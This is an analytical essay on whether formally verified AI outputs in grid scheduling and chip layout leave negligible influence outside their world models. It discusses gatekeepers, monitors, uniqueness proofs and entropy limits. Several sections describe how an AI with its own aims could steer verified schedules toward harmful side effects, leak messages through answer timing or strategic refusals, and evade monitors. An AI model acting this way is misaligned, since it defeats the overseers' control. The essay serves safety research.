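# Whether the unmodeled influence of verified AI outputs is negligible in narrow technical domains

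## What a verified output is and what its guarantee does not cover

A verified output is a schedule, design or command that an AI system produces with a mathematical proof that the output meets a stated safety requirement. A separate program checks the proof before the output is delivered. The idea comes from AI safety research, and it appeals because people don't have to trust or understand the AI system as long as they trust the checking program and the proof's starting assumptions. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, and every model leaves something out. A timetable for power stations can satisfy every equation in a model of the grid and still change how control room operators work or what a town pays for electricity.

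People disagree about how much these side effects matter in narrow technical domains such as power-grid scheduling and chip layout. Some expect them to be negligible because the output acts only through equipment that engineers understand well. Others point to the operators, markets and institutions that respond to the output. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing precisely what the proof covers and what would count as an effect outside it.

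### World model, specification and verifier

The architecture goes back to a position paper with seventeen authors. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to build AI systems out of an AI component and three further parts. (They do not claim to have invented the division, which they trace to a problem-solving program of 1961.)

One part is the world model, a mathematical description of the output's surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution, because some uncertainties are hard to quantify. Another part is the safety specification, which formally states which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. It might require, for example, that the chance of overloading any power line stay below one in a million. The verifier then computes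 or bounds that chance for the output and supplies a certificate that outsiders can check. An output is released only if the verifier approves it.

Without a world model, a checker can only compare inputs with outputs. It can confirm that a schedule for power plants has an entry for every plant and every hour, but it cannot determine whether the power will stay on.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them, but they don't ask for a complete model of the world. A sound overapproximation allows at least everything the real system can do, so anything proved about the model also holds in reality. If a plant can raise its output by somewhere between 4 and 6 megawatts a minute, a model that allows anything from 3 to 7 is sound, though less precise. For people, whom no one can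 model both accurately and legibly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, meaning that the model lists possible behaviors without probabilities and the proof must cover every one. They also accept combining rigorous models of the engineering with weaker ones of the social surroundings.

The definition requires the world model to cover only what is "relevant to the safety specification". If engineers write a specification purely about voltages and plant limits, the model may leave out wages, prices and staffing, and the resulting guarantee can be sound without covering them. A more accurate physical model would not close this gap. The paper notes that even a perfect model of physical dynamics leaves open whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

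### From gatekeeper to toolkit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called the safeguard a gatekeeper, a component that checks the proof and lets only outputs that pass reach the world. The thesis planned a demonstration in at least one narrow domain and listed electricity grids first among its examples. It gave two different descriptions of what the world model should contain. In one place the model describes the "task-relevant aspects" of the world, and in another the aim is to capture all the causal pathways by which a deployment may cause harm. For example, an exhausted control-room operator is plausibly on a pathway to harm but would hardly count as an aspect of the task.

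ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI capabilities had advanced faster than the programme had anticipated, and that its tools would no longer be narrowly focused on controlling physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis that replaced the original, Ammann sets out to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". ARIA's page for the £59 million programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. It also reports that ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment.

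Energy dispatch and hardware are still on Ammann's list of possible domains, and PSAL Oxford's project *ARIA SAGEflex* applies the gatekeeper idea to electricity grids. But the claim that narrow physical domains leave little influence outside the model has lost what looked like its most obvious large-scale test. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and audit. One of those assumptions concerns what the model omits, so the question still matters.

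### A daily schedule for power plants

Large power plants take hours to start, and starting them costs money, so grid operators decide a day ahead which plants to switch on. This decision is called unit commitment. Operators make it by solving an optimization problem to find the cheapest on/off schedule that meets demand and keeps every plant within its limits.

*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) uses a compact version of the unit commitment problem based on an Irish test system. The inputs are hourly demand, wind output and solar output for 72 hours, the initial state of each plant, and the costs and technical limits of 51 thermal plants. The output is one on-or-off decision per plant per hour, or 3,672 in all. Real operators use more inputs. PS-Wiki's *Security Constrained Unit Commitment* (2026) quotes the New York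 grid operator's list, which includes the plants' price bids, maintenance schedules for transmission equipment, and the limits of the network.

The check tests the schedule against each constraint. Each running plant must stay between its minimum and maximum output and change output no faster than its machinery allows. Once switched on or off, a plant must stay that way for a minimum time. Together the plants must meet demand in every hour. For a single schedule and a single forecast, the proof is little more than substituting each plant's planned output into the inequalities. If the schedule must work for every demand curve within some range, a real proof is needed because the curves can't all be tried.

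The formal statement can be long. *Solving the Grid Optimization Competition Challenge 3 Problem*, slides from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes one with 62 pages and 320 equations. Holzer (2023), describing how that competition evaluates entries, separates hard constraints, such as plant and voltage limits, from soft ones, such as the balance of supply and demand, which an entry may violate for a penalty. Pramita and O'Sullivan likewise charge $12,533 for each megawatt-hour of demand that a schedule fails to serve. A safety specification would have to replace such penalties with hard limits.

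Research on AI for unit commitment already follows a modest version of the gatekeeper pattern, because learned schedules can be unusable on their own. One very fast learned method in *Learning to Fix* (2026) produced a workable schedule in only 58 of 525 test cases. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) shows a predicted schedule that matched the reference solution in 98.7% of its entries but was still unusable because some plants switched on or off too soon. In its framework, a neural network proposes a schedule, fixed rules repair it, and a conventional solver enforces the constraints. Every test schedule produced by the full process was feasible. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) gives a language model an even smaller role. The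 model picks out on-off decisions that rarely change between similar days, and the solver still enforces all the constraints.

A schedule that passes verification acts on the world through an actuator, the equipment through which an output is meant to have its effect. Here the actuators are the controllers that start the generators and set how much power they produce. People at the grid operator and the plants usually stand between the schedule and the controllers. Ammann distinguishes certified decision support, where a tool recommends and people act, from a closed loop, where a certified controller runs the equipment alongside a monitor and a backup. Unit commitment is mostly closer to decision support.

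### A chip layout

A chip begins as a circuit description, which lists the components and the connections between them. Layout turns this into geometry. The inputs are the circuit description, the available area, the target speed, and the factory's rules about which shapes it can manufacture. The output is a file with the exact position of every shape, possibly billions of them, on every layer of the chip.

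Software then checks the file in several ways. A design-rule check confirms that no wire is too thin and no gap too narrow for the factory to produce reliably. Another program reconstructs the circuit from the geometry and compares it with the original description. Timing analysis confirms that signals arrive soon enough, and other tools estimate power use and voltage drops. The world model consists of the electrical and manufacturing models that these checks use.

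The actuator is a set of masks, the plates through which light prints each layer's pattern onto silicon. Masks are expensive, so a layout is much harder to reverse than a schedule. A poor schedule lasts one to three days, while a layout remains in every copy of the chip for as long as it is used.

### Influence outside the model

An omitted variable is anything the output can affect that the world model does not represent. Unmodeled influence is the effect of an output on omitted variables and, through them, on people or on the modeled system. The indirect effect on the modeled system is easy to overlook. Suppose a schedule runs a plant so hard that its owner postpones a repair. The model does not represent the owner's decision, but that decision changes the plant's availability next month, which the model does represent.

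To put a size on such influence, take some event E among the omitted variables and write P(E | do(a)) for the probability of E if someone puts output a into effect. The "do" marks an intervention. An ordinary conditional probability would also pick up whatever led people to choose a in the first place: cold weather brings both certain schedules and high heating bills, without the schedules causing the bills. The choice effect on E is then

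choice effect = max P(E | do(a)) − min P(E | do(a)),

with the maximum and minimum taken over all outputs a that pass verification. It tells us how far an AI system could push E up or down without ever failing a check, which is the figure to worry about if the system might have aims of its own. It is a worst case. A system indifferent to E may never use the room it has, and the amount of room depends partly on how many outputs pass.

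The deployment effect asks a different question, namely what changes because the AI system is in use at all:

deployment effect = P(E | do(use the system)) − P(E | do(keep existing practice)).

Either the choice effect or the deployment effect can be large while the other is zero. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the probability of a particular plant's crew working through the weekend ranges from 20% under one verified schedule to 70% under another. The choice effect is 50 percentage points. If the probability was 40% under the old scheduling method and is still 40% under the new one, the deployment effect is zero. Conversely, the choice between two verified chip layouts probably doesn't affect whether a company hires fewer layout engineers next year, but having a machine that produces verified layouts might affect it a lot.

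Both quantities differ from plain error in a variable that the model contains. The benchmark of Pramita and O'Sullivan shows the difference because it is so simplified. It assumes perfect wind forecasts. Real forecasts miss, and a schedule that passed every check may then leave the grid short of power. But wind is in the model and the schedule does not cause it, so the remedy is to prove the schedule safe for a range of wind instead of a single curve. The benchmark also lets most plants shut down from any output level, which real plants cannot always do. This is a wrong rule about a modeled variable, and correcting the rule fixes it. Flows through transmission lines, by contrast, are omitted variables. The benchmark treats the whole country as a single point, so it contains no lines, yet the choice of plants affects how much power flows through each of them. In New York's version the same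 flows are in the model, so an error about them would be plain error. Whether something is omitted depends on the particular world model, and one way to shrink unmodeled influence is to model more.

Influence is also different from harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition on which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome. A schedule that moves a night shift from one town to another influences both towns, but whether it harms anyone depends on the default and on how we value the outcomes, and P(E | do(a)) includes neither. The default is also hard to choose. Dalrymple measures harm against what would have happened had the AI done nothing, and Ammann gives the same comparison as an example. This comparison is hard to interpret for a daily power schedule, because somebody else still has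 to schedule the plants if the AI does nothing. Existing practice is a more usable baseline, so the deployment effect refers to it.

### Negligible compared with what

Suppose the proof establishes that harm by the routes in the model has probability at most p, and suppose harm by omitted routes has probability r. The probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum:

P(harm) ≤ p + r.

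This holds whether or not the routes are independent, but it requires the world model to be right about what it contains, since any error there would add another term. The proof gives only p. Estimating r requires other evidence or an argument, such as the one from well-understood equipment.

If r is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in a million, the bound on total harm is 1.01 in 10,000. Improving the proof a thousandfold, so that p is 1 in a billion, lowers that bound by only about 1%, while halving r instead would lower it by almost half. If r were 1 in 10 billion, the same improvement in the proof would make the bound about 900 times smaller. So when the aim is a very strong guarantee, r is negligible only if it is small compared with p, not just small in everyday terms.

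The risk of harm by an omitted route grows with repetition. If each daily schedule has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm, the chance that it happens at least once in a year is about 3.6%. A proved bound of 1 in a million per schedule keeps the yearly chance of harm by the modeled routes under 0.04%.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a related adjustment. They note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 72-hour schedule in hourly steps, with ε at 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is 99.3%. The adjustment covers ways the real world could break the specification, but not harm that the specification never mentions, which can occur even when the specification holds. The r in the sum has to include both.

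The choice effect also differs from r. If every verified schedule harms someone with the same nonzero probability, the choice effect on that harm is zero while r is not. For any given output, r is at most the harm under the least harmful verified output plus the choice effect. An AI system could steer the choice effect, but the rest of the harm comes with any output that passes verification, and some of it may come with existing practice too. Someone deciding whether to replace the current scheduling method would therefore compare r with the harm that method already causes, and might reasonably accept an r far larger than p.

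## The argument that narrow domains leave little unmodeled influence

A proof bounds only p, so anyone who thinks that r, the probability of harm by routes outside the model, is negligible needs a separate argument. For power grids and chip layouts, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The output affects the world only through its intended interface, such as the file that tells generators' controllers when to start.
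2. Engineers understand the equipment behind that interface well enough to model everything it does that matters.
3. A cautious model covers the people and organizations further downstream, or else their reactions average out.
4. Whatever remains is small compared with the risk that the proof bounds.

If all of this is true, r is negligible. This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers who defend verified AI have made several of its claims, usually while explaining which domains suit their methods, but none asserts the conclusion without qualification.

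### The interface

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, comes closest to stating the claim about the interface in a comment on the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Omohundro writes that the AI system may compute anything, but its solution can affect the world only after a gatekeeper has checked the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also list as a core feature of their approach that the AI system never interacts with the world directly. Both describe how engineers should build the system, so whether a particular system can affect the world without passing the gatekeeper has to be checked case by case.

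Omohundro adds that proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can get in only through the designed digital channels, but that guarding against physical attacks also requires a model of the device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Another commenter on Ammann's post points out that an AI system could leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. (Ammann would also require a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system could not send messages through its choice of solution.) Such leaks are probably a minor concern for a program that writes one schedule a day on an isolated computer. That condition fails for AI agents that have other routes to the outside, as incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 showed.

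Even if the AI system's schedule leaves only through a perfectly sealed interface, it can reach people as well as the controller. Operators read the schedule, plant owners plan around it, and traders may be able to infer parts of it.

### The equipment

In his founding thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple turned the claim about equipment into criteria for choosing a domain. The problem should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences in starting conditions don't ruin the forecast. The difficulty should come from the number of components or, less ideally, from slow computation.

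Ammann similarly thinks the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding and without dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. For chips, Omohundro cites the design rules that semiconductor specialists write, which give strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended. These rules are deliberately cautious. A rule might forbid gaps between wires below a certain width, even though many narrower gaps would have printed correctly, and the margin absorbs factory variations that nobody models in detail.

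These are good reasons to think engineers can model a grid or a chip well enough to prove useful things about it, but they don't show that the grid has little effect on everything else. Engineers also understand dams very well, and a flawless model of the water flow can leave out the fishing villages downstream.

Dalrymple also treated the grid as connected to its surroundings. The founding thesis called for tools to connect models of different domains, and one of its examples was an epidemic lockdown changing electricity demand. Besides grids, its list of candidate applications included epidemics, robots in human environments and complex business processes, where human behavior is a large part of the problem. So the criteria select domains that are feasible to model, whether or not they have much influence outside themselves.

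### The people downstream

There are two ways to deal with people in the argument, and they rest on different mathematics.

The cautious way to model human behavior is nondeterminism, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Suppose engineers expect a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts and prove a schedule safe for anything between 4,750 and 5,250 (the numbers are invented). If households use more electricity because they heard that the new scheduling system is reliable, the proof still holds as long as total demand stays in that range. The engineers don't need to know why people changed their behavior. But the range has to be wide enough, and it covers only people's effect on demand. Joar Skalse, Dalrymple's co-first author on the paper, would rather avoid modeling human behavior where possible. That preference is sensible when choosing a domain, but a model that leaves people out doesn't show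 how much the output affects them.

The other way is to rely on averages. Ammann considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways the law of large numbers can't smooth out. By implication, it may be suitable where that law does apply. If N people's reactions vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their average is σ/√N. For a million households, that is a thousandth of σ, so a model can treat their total demand as nearly predictable.

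The independence is doing most of the work here. If every pair of reactions has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ρ at 0.01 and a million households, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.1σ, a hundred times larger than if the households were independent. Adding more households barely reduces it. A widely followed schedule itself creates correlation, because everyone who reacts to it is reacting to the same thing.

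Averaging also removes only random variation, so a shift that all households share remains. If a schedule leads each household to use about 2% less electricity in the evening, the total falls by about 2% however many households there are. In a different context, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, in which case a good early safety record would no longer apply. Those drivers would all be shifting in the same direction, so their changes would not cancel out.

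Large numbers therefore make an average reaction easier to measure and model, which is probably all Ammann means. They don't make the reaction small, and they help little in a control room with a few people on shift.

### The size of what remains

The remaining risk, r, is negligible only if it is small compared with p, the risk that the proof bounds. None of the defenders gives a figure for r in any domain. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment and that its critics haven't refuted it. One can accept both claims and still think r is a thousand times larger than p.

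Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to an argument about the size of the unmodeled influence when they respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They say the model should include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This helps when engineers know where the model might be wrong. For example, they can widen the range for wind output if they distrust the forecast, but they can't do this for a variable nobody has thought of.

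If engineers modeled every effect relevant to the specification, as required, r would contain only harms that the specification doesn't cover. A broad specification would leave few such harms, but engineers would have to model markets and institutions, so the domain would no longer be narrow. A narrow specification makes the modeling easier but leaves more of the possible harm in r. The premise about equipment is therefore most plausible for narrow specifications, while the premise about size needs broad ones.

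### The objection that the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to the division into model, specification and verifier: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modeling, which means listing the things that could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

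Andrew Dickson, another critic, whom Ammann quotes, argues that any guarantee will concern only a severely simplified picture of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but none for the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the program. Dickson adds that a useful model needs detailed data about its starting state, and expects any guarantees to cover only short periods.

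The defenders agree that the proof concerns a model. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the approach doesn't depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero, since the specification may be about the probability of harm. But a probabilistic specification doesn't solve the problem of omitted variables, because a probability calculated in a model without maintenance crews will not include the risk to them.

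A better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage for the assumptions that someone wrote down. An auditor can test the claim that a plant raises its output by 3 to 7 megawatts a minute. It's much harder to notice that the model leaves out the possibility that an owner will postpone a repair because of the schedule. Threat modeling is better suited to finding such gaps because it starts with possible harms and works back to their causes. The two methods complement each other, since the proof bounds p and a list of threats is a first step toward estimating r.

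The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how a narrow specification can move the hard question from the proof to the people who approve the specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticized a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark as requiring machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which is far beyond current biology. Omohundro replied that the proposal was much simpler: a biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. That is feasible because the board has to decide which sequences are safe. Similarly, it is manageable to prove that a power schedule meets a specification about voltages and plant limits, but any effects on working hours or electricity bills are left to whoever approved the specification, who may not have considered them.

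Both critics, however, draw their most striking examples from open-ended domains, including chatbots and living organisms. Modeling the physics of a power grid is routine by comparison. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood closed domains when arguing that their approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when arguing that it is important. For a grid or a chip, the objection is therefore weaker against the model of the equipment, but it still applies fully to everything beyond the equipment.

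### How far a cautious model reaches

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that models can use sound overapproximation. Such a model only has to state true limits, such as that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, so it does not need complete data about the starting conditions.

A plant owner might postpone a repair because the schedule runs the plant so hard. No sensor records that decision, so the model omits it, but the model can still cover its consequences for the grid. A proof that holds whichever single plant fails also holds when this one fails, whatever the reason. This is the strongest case for the view that narrow domains are safe, because engineers only have to bound what people can do to the grid, without explaining their behavior.

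But the same scheduling method might run ten plants hard, and four owners might postpone repairs. Two plants could then fail in the same cold week, which the proof doesn't cover. The engineers can allow for two simultaneous failures, or three, and pay for more spare capacity each time. If they allow for every plant failing at once, no schedule passes. For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that sound models will be "non-vacuous", meaning tight enough to prove anything useful. That seems too pessimistic for physical equipment, given how well design rules work, but the doubt is harder to dismiss for human behavior, because nobody has a comparable way to establish how wide a range of behavior to allow for.

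Covering a wider range of plant failures also doesn't address harm outside the grid. A worker could be injured at a badly maintained plant without any loss of power, and the proof would still be correct. Ammann's own example from biology has the same limit. To guarantee that a virus can't infect humans, Ammann proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. Although this check is cautious enough to rule out some helpful gene therapies, a virus that passes it could still wipe out a wheat crop.

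### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with the model while the system is operating. If they don't match, a more conservative backup controller takes over. Ammann describes one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. At each step, it only has to verify that the system will stay, for at least the next two steps, in states from which the simpler backup controller could restore safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is always safe. If the forecast shows that the system will leave those states, the backup takes over before it does.

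A model can work well even when it leaves out some physics. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was too complicated to model exactly, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. They had no certified limit on the error, but an error would soon show up in the ball's flight, which a monitor could compare with the prediction.

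A postponed repair, by contrast, may affect nothing that anyone measures for months, until the plant breaks down. Under Dalrymple's thesis, the monitor would watch the sensor readings and estimates used in the safety certificate. If the certificate doesn't involve maintenance, the monitor need not track it.

Cautious models make this problem worse. A model that allows any one plant to fail at any time is consistent with a failure every two years and with a failure every month, so a monitor that only checks for contradictions with the model would raise no alarm while the plant deteriorated. A monitor with an expected failure rate might catch the change after several months, but someone would first have to decide that the failure rate was worth watching, and it would then no longer be a completely omitted variable.

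Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The second claim goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring can test that. Still, anyone who relies on a monitor is relying on something besides the proof, and should say which errors the monitor can detect and how quickly.

Backup controllers are also limited because they restore only the part of the world that the model describes. The natural backup for a daily power schedule is the previous scheduling method. Switching to it would produce a workable timetable but would not carry out the repairs that owners had already skipped. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply shutting down a safety-critical system, such as the controller of a moving car, may be dangerous, so the backup must itself be trustworthy. For a chip layout,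 there is hardly anything to switch to once the factory has made the chips.

### Short horizons and the bound over many steps

The remaining reply is to limit how long each guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or operations move to a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify and leaves less time for the model to go wrong.

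Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, with ε as the highest chance of the model being wrong at any one step, shows how much time matters. Consider real-time dispatch, which adjusts plants' output to follow demand. If instructions go out every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound for one day is

(1 − 0.0001)²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.97.

So the model holds through the day with a probability of about 97%. For a week the bound is 82%. A year has 105,120 steps, and the bound falls to about 0.003%, which is no assurance at all. (The true figure may be much better, since this is only a lower bound and a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.)

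For a 99% chance of no errors over a whole year, (1 − ε)¹⁰⁵¹²⁰ must equal 0.99, so the error rate per step, ε, must be about 1 in 10 million. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low. If every step were an independent trial, 95% confidence would require roughly 31 million steps without an error, or about 300 years of operation on one grid. Shorter horizons help considerably against errors of this kind. For 99% over a single day, ε only has to be about 1 in 29,000, and the corresponding test would take about ten months.

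Shorter horizons help much less with omissions. The formula suits errors that arise afresh at each step, such as a passing disturbance that the model doesn't allow for, but a model that leaves out the owners' decisions does so from the start. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this omission makes the model wrong at every step, and otherwise it does no harm. Then ε is at least 5%, and the bound for a day drops below one in a million. That is far too pessimistic, since the model still has a 95% chance of being right throughout the day. The chance is the same for five minutes or a year, so shortening the horizon doesn't improve it.

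Some influence builds up too slowly to notice over a short horizon. The wear from one day's schedule is tiny, so a model that ignores it may be adequate for that day. But each new verification starts from the measured state of the grid, which includes voltages and plant output but not overdue repairs. Every schedule in a year can therefore pass while the plants become less reliable month by month, and the decline would appear in the maintenance records long before it appeared in any of the proofs.

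## How much choice a specification leaves to the AI system

On most days, more than one schedule would pass verification, and the AI system picks which one the grid uses. The choice effect is how much that pick can change something outside the model. It is zero if only one schedule passes, but if a million pass, a capable system might find one that wears out a particular plant, and the proof would still be valid.

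Having many passing outputs makes a large choice effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. A million chip layouts that differ only in the position of one wire may all affect the world in the same way. But engineers can't easily tell which differences are harmless when the harm would involve variables that nobody modeled, so it may be easier to limit the choice.

### One correct answer or none

Ammann proposes that an AI system also be required to prove that its solution is unique. The system could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so it would control at most one bit of information. Where that requirement is too demanding, Ammann would cap the entropy of the system's choice, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record which answer it picked. Ten bits are enough to tell 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers apart.

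Ammann was concerned about hidden messages, but a specification that leaves the system no choice between outputs also prevents it from choosing one for its side effects.

Declining is still a choice, though. If the operator uses the old scheduling method whenever the system declines, the system decides each day which of two schedules the grid gets. Over a year that adds up to 365 bits, enough to encode about 45 characters of text or to have the old method used on exactly the coldest days. Frequent refusals would at least be easy to notice.

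Uniqueness is also much harder to prove than correctness. For a schedule from the benchmark with 3,672 on-or-off decisions, a program would have to rule out every other combination of those decisions. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, describe how this can work. A program searches exhaustively for all solutions up to a given cost, and if it finds only one, the search itself certifies that the solution is unique. (The program needn't try the combinations one by one, because it can discard whole groups whose cheapest possible member is too expensive.)

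A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique answers. For grids and chips, the fraction is probably close to zero unless engineers add conditions to their current specifications.

### What a limit on the choice buys

Suppose N outputs pass verification, and output i causes some omitted event E with probability pᵢ. Call the average of these probabilities m. The largest can't exceed the sum of them all, so

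max pᵢ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = N × m.

If 1,024 outputs pass and their average probability of causing E is 1 in a million, the worst output causes E with a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000. The choice effect can't be larger than that. The worst output reaches this bound only if the other 1,023 have no chance of causing E.

Each additional bit of choice doubles the bound. At 20 bits, N is just over a million, so N × m exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. A limit on the choice therefore helps only if it is well below log₂(1/m) bits. The rarer the event is on average, the more choice people can leave to the system while keeping the bound useful.

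The bound also weakens with repetition. If the system used its full ten bits against people every day, and the days were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 31%, compared with about 0.04% for a system that picked at random. The bound is even weaker for slow effects such as wear, because they depend on the whole sequence of schedules. Ten bits a day add up to 3,650 bits of choice over a year, so the formula gives no useful bound for a system that plans that far ahead.

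Limiting entropy instead of the number of outputs is harder than it sounds, and Ammann doesn't specify how to measure entropy. The ordinary entropy of a choice is zero if the system always makes the same choice in the same situation. A system that reliably picks the most harmful schedule therefore has zero entropy and sends no hidden message, but still does as much damage as the specification allows.

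For side effects, it makes more sense to measure how far the system's choices depart from a random pick among the passing outputs. Even then, limiting the average departure can leave E likely. Suppose one in a million passing schedules is certain to cause E and the rest never do. A system that uses a harmful schedule half the time, and otherwise picks at random, departs from random picking by only about nine bits on average (in the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). An average limit of ten bits would therefore allow a 50% chance of E. A stricter rule is that the system may pick no output more than K times as often as a random draw would, which limits the probability of E to at most K × m. With K at 1,024, that limit is again about 1 in 1,000.

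### How many outputs pass

Ten bits is very little compared with the amount of choice in laying out a chip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) describe Google's AI system for arranging the components of a chip. They calculate that placing 1,000 clusters of components on a grid with 1,000 cells allows on the order of 1,000! arrangements, which is more than 10²⁵⁰⁰, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for the board game Go. Specifying one of 1,000! arrangements takes about 8,530 bits.

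That figure counts arrangements before applying the constraints, which rule out a great many. But to bring the number down to 1,024, the constraints would have to reject all but about one arrangement in 10²⁵⁶⁵. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ passed, the system would still have more than 5,200 bits of choice.

Nobody has counted the layouts of a real chip that pass, but there is some evidence that very different ones do. In an earlier account of the same work, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the system's layouts with those of human designers for five blocks of a Google chip. Each block had up to a few hundred large components and millions of small ones. Both the human and the AI layouts met the timing and congestion criteria for every block, and they weren't minor variations on each other. For one block, the AI layout took up 16% less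 area and used 12% less power. (A finished layout has to pass further checks, which would narrow the choice somewhat.)

The choice is also large in power scheduling, partly because operators don't insist on the cheapest possible schedule. The scheduling software calculates a lower bound on the cost of any workable schedule. As Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs explain in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, the software stops when it finds a schedule within a set tolerance of that bound, or when time runs out. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) gives 0.1% and 0.001% as typical gaps in practice. If a day's power costs $20 million (an invented figure), a 0.1% gap leaves room to schedule the plants differently, at an added cost of up to about $20,000.

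Eldridge and colleagues solved four test cases based on PJM, a large US grid operator, with about 1,000 generators each. They kept every schedule the software found while solving that was within 0.1% of the best, which gave them between 15 and 23 per case. The true number must be far higher. The software wasn't trying to list them all, and Viens and colleagues point out that if two parts of a network each have several equally good solutions, any solution for one part may combine with any for the other. Ten independent parts with two equally good options each would give 1,024 schedules, and twenty would give more than a million, which is enough to make the bound useless when m is 1 in a million.

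At present nobody makes this choice on purpose. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* calls it "random", even though it affects what plant owners earn. In a small example from Viens and colleagues, two identical plants could each supply a town's 100 megawatts at the same cost, and the software assigned everything to one of them, though nothing in the problem gave a reason to prefer it. An AI system that proposes schedules could make such choices systematically. Even in the method where a language model fixes some of the on-off decisions and a conventional solver makes the rest, the language model influences which workable schedule results.

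### Tie-breaking rules and tighter tolerances

Engineers could force a single answer by adding a rule that only one passing output satisfies. For example, they could write each schedule as a string of zeros and ones and accept only the passing string that comes first in numerical order. The AI system would then have to prove that no earlier string passes.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies proofs of this kind, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a checker with limited computing power. Whatever the prover does, the checker must, with high probability, either output the one designated answer or reject. The paper shows that a few rounds of questions are enough for some problems, such as matching up two differently labeled copies of the same network.

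Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to be enough for NP-complete problems, a large family of hard problems. If it were enough, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its third level, which most theorists don't expect. This holds for any rule that designates an answer, so a cleverer rule than numerical order wouldn't help. Finding a power schedule below a given cost is in general at least as hard as these problems, but the result concerns the worst case, and the schedule for a typical day may be much easier. Some other problems are easier in general. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) presents protocols for problems that computers can solve reasonably fast, in which checking that an answer is the designated one takes less work than finding it.

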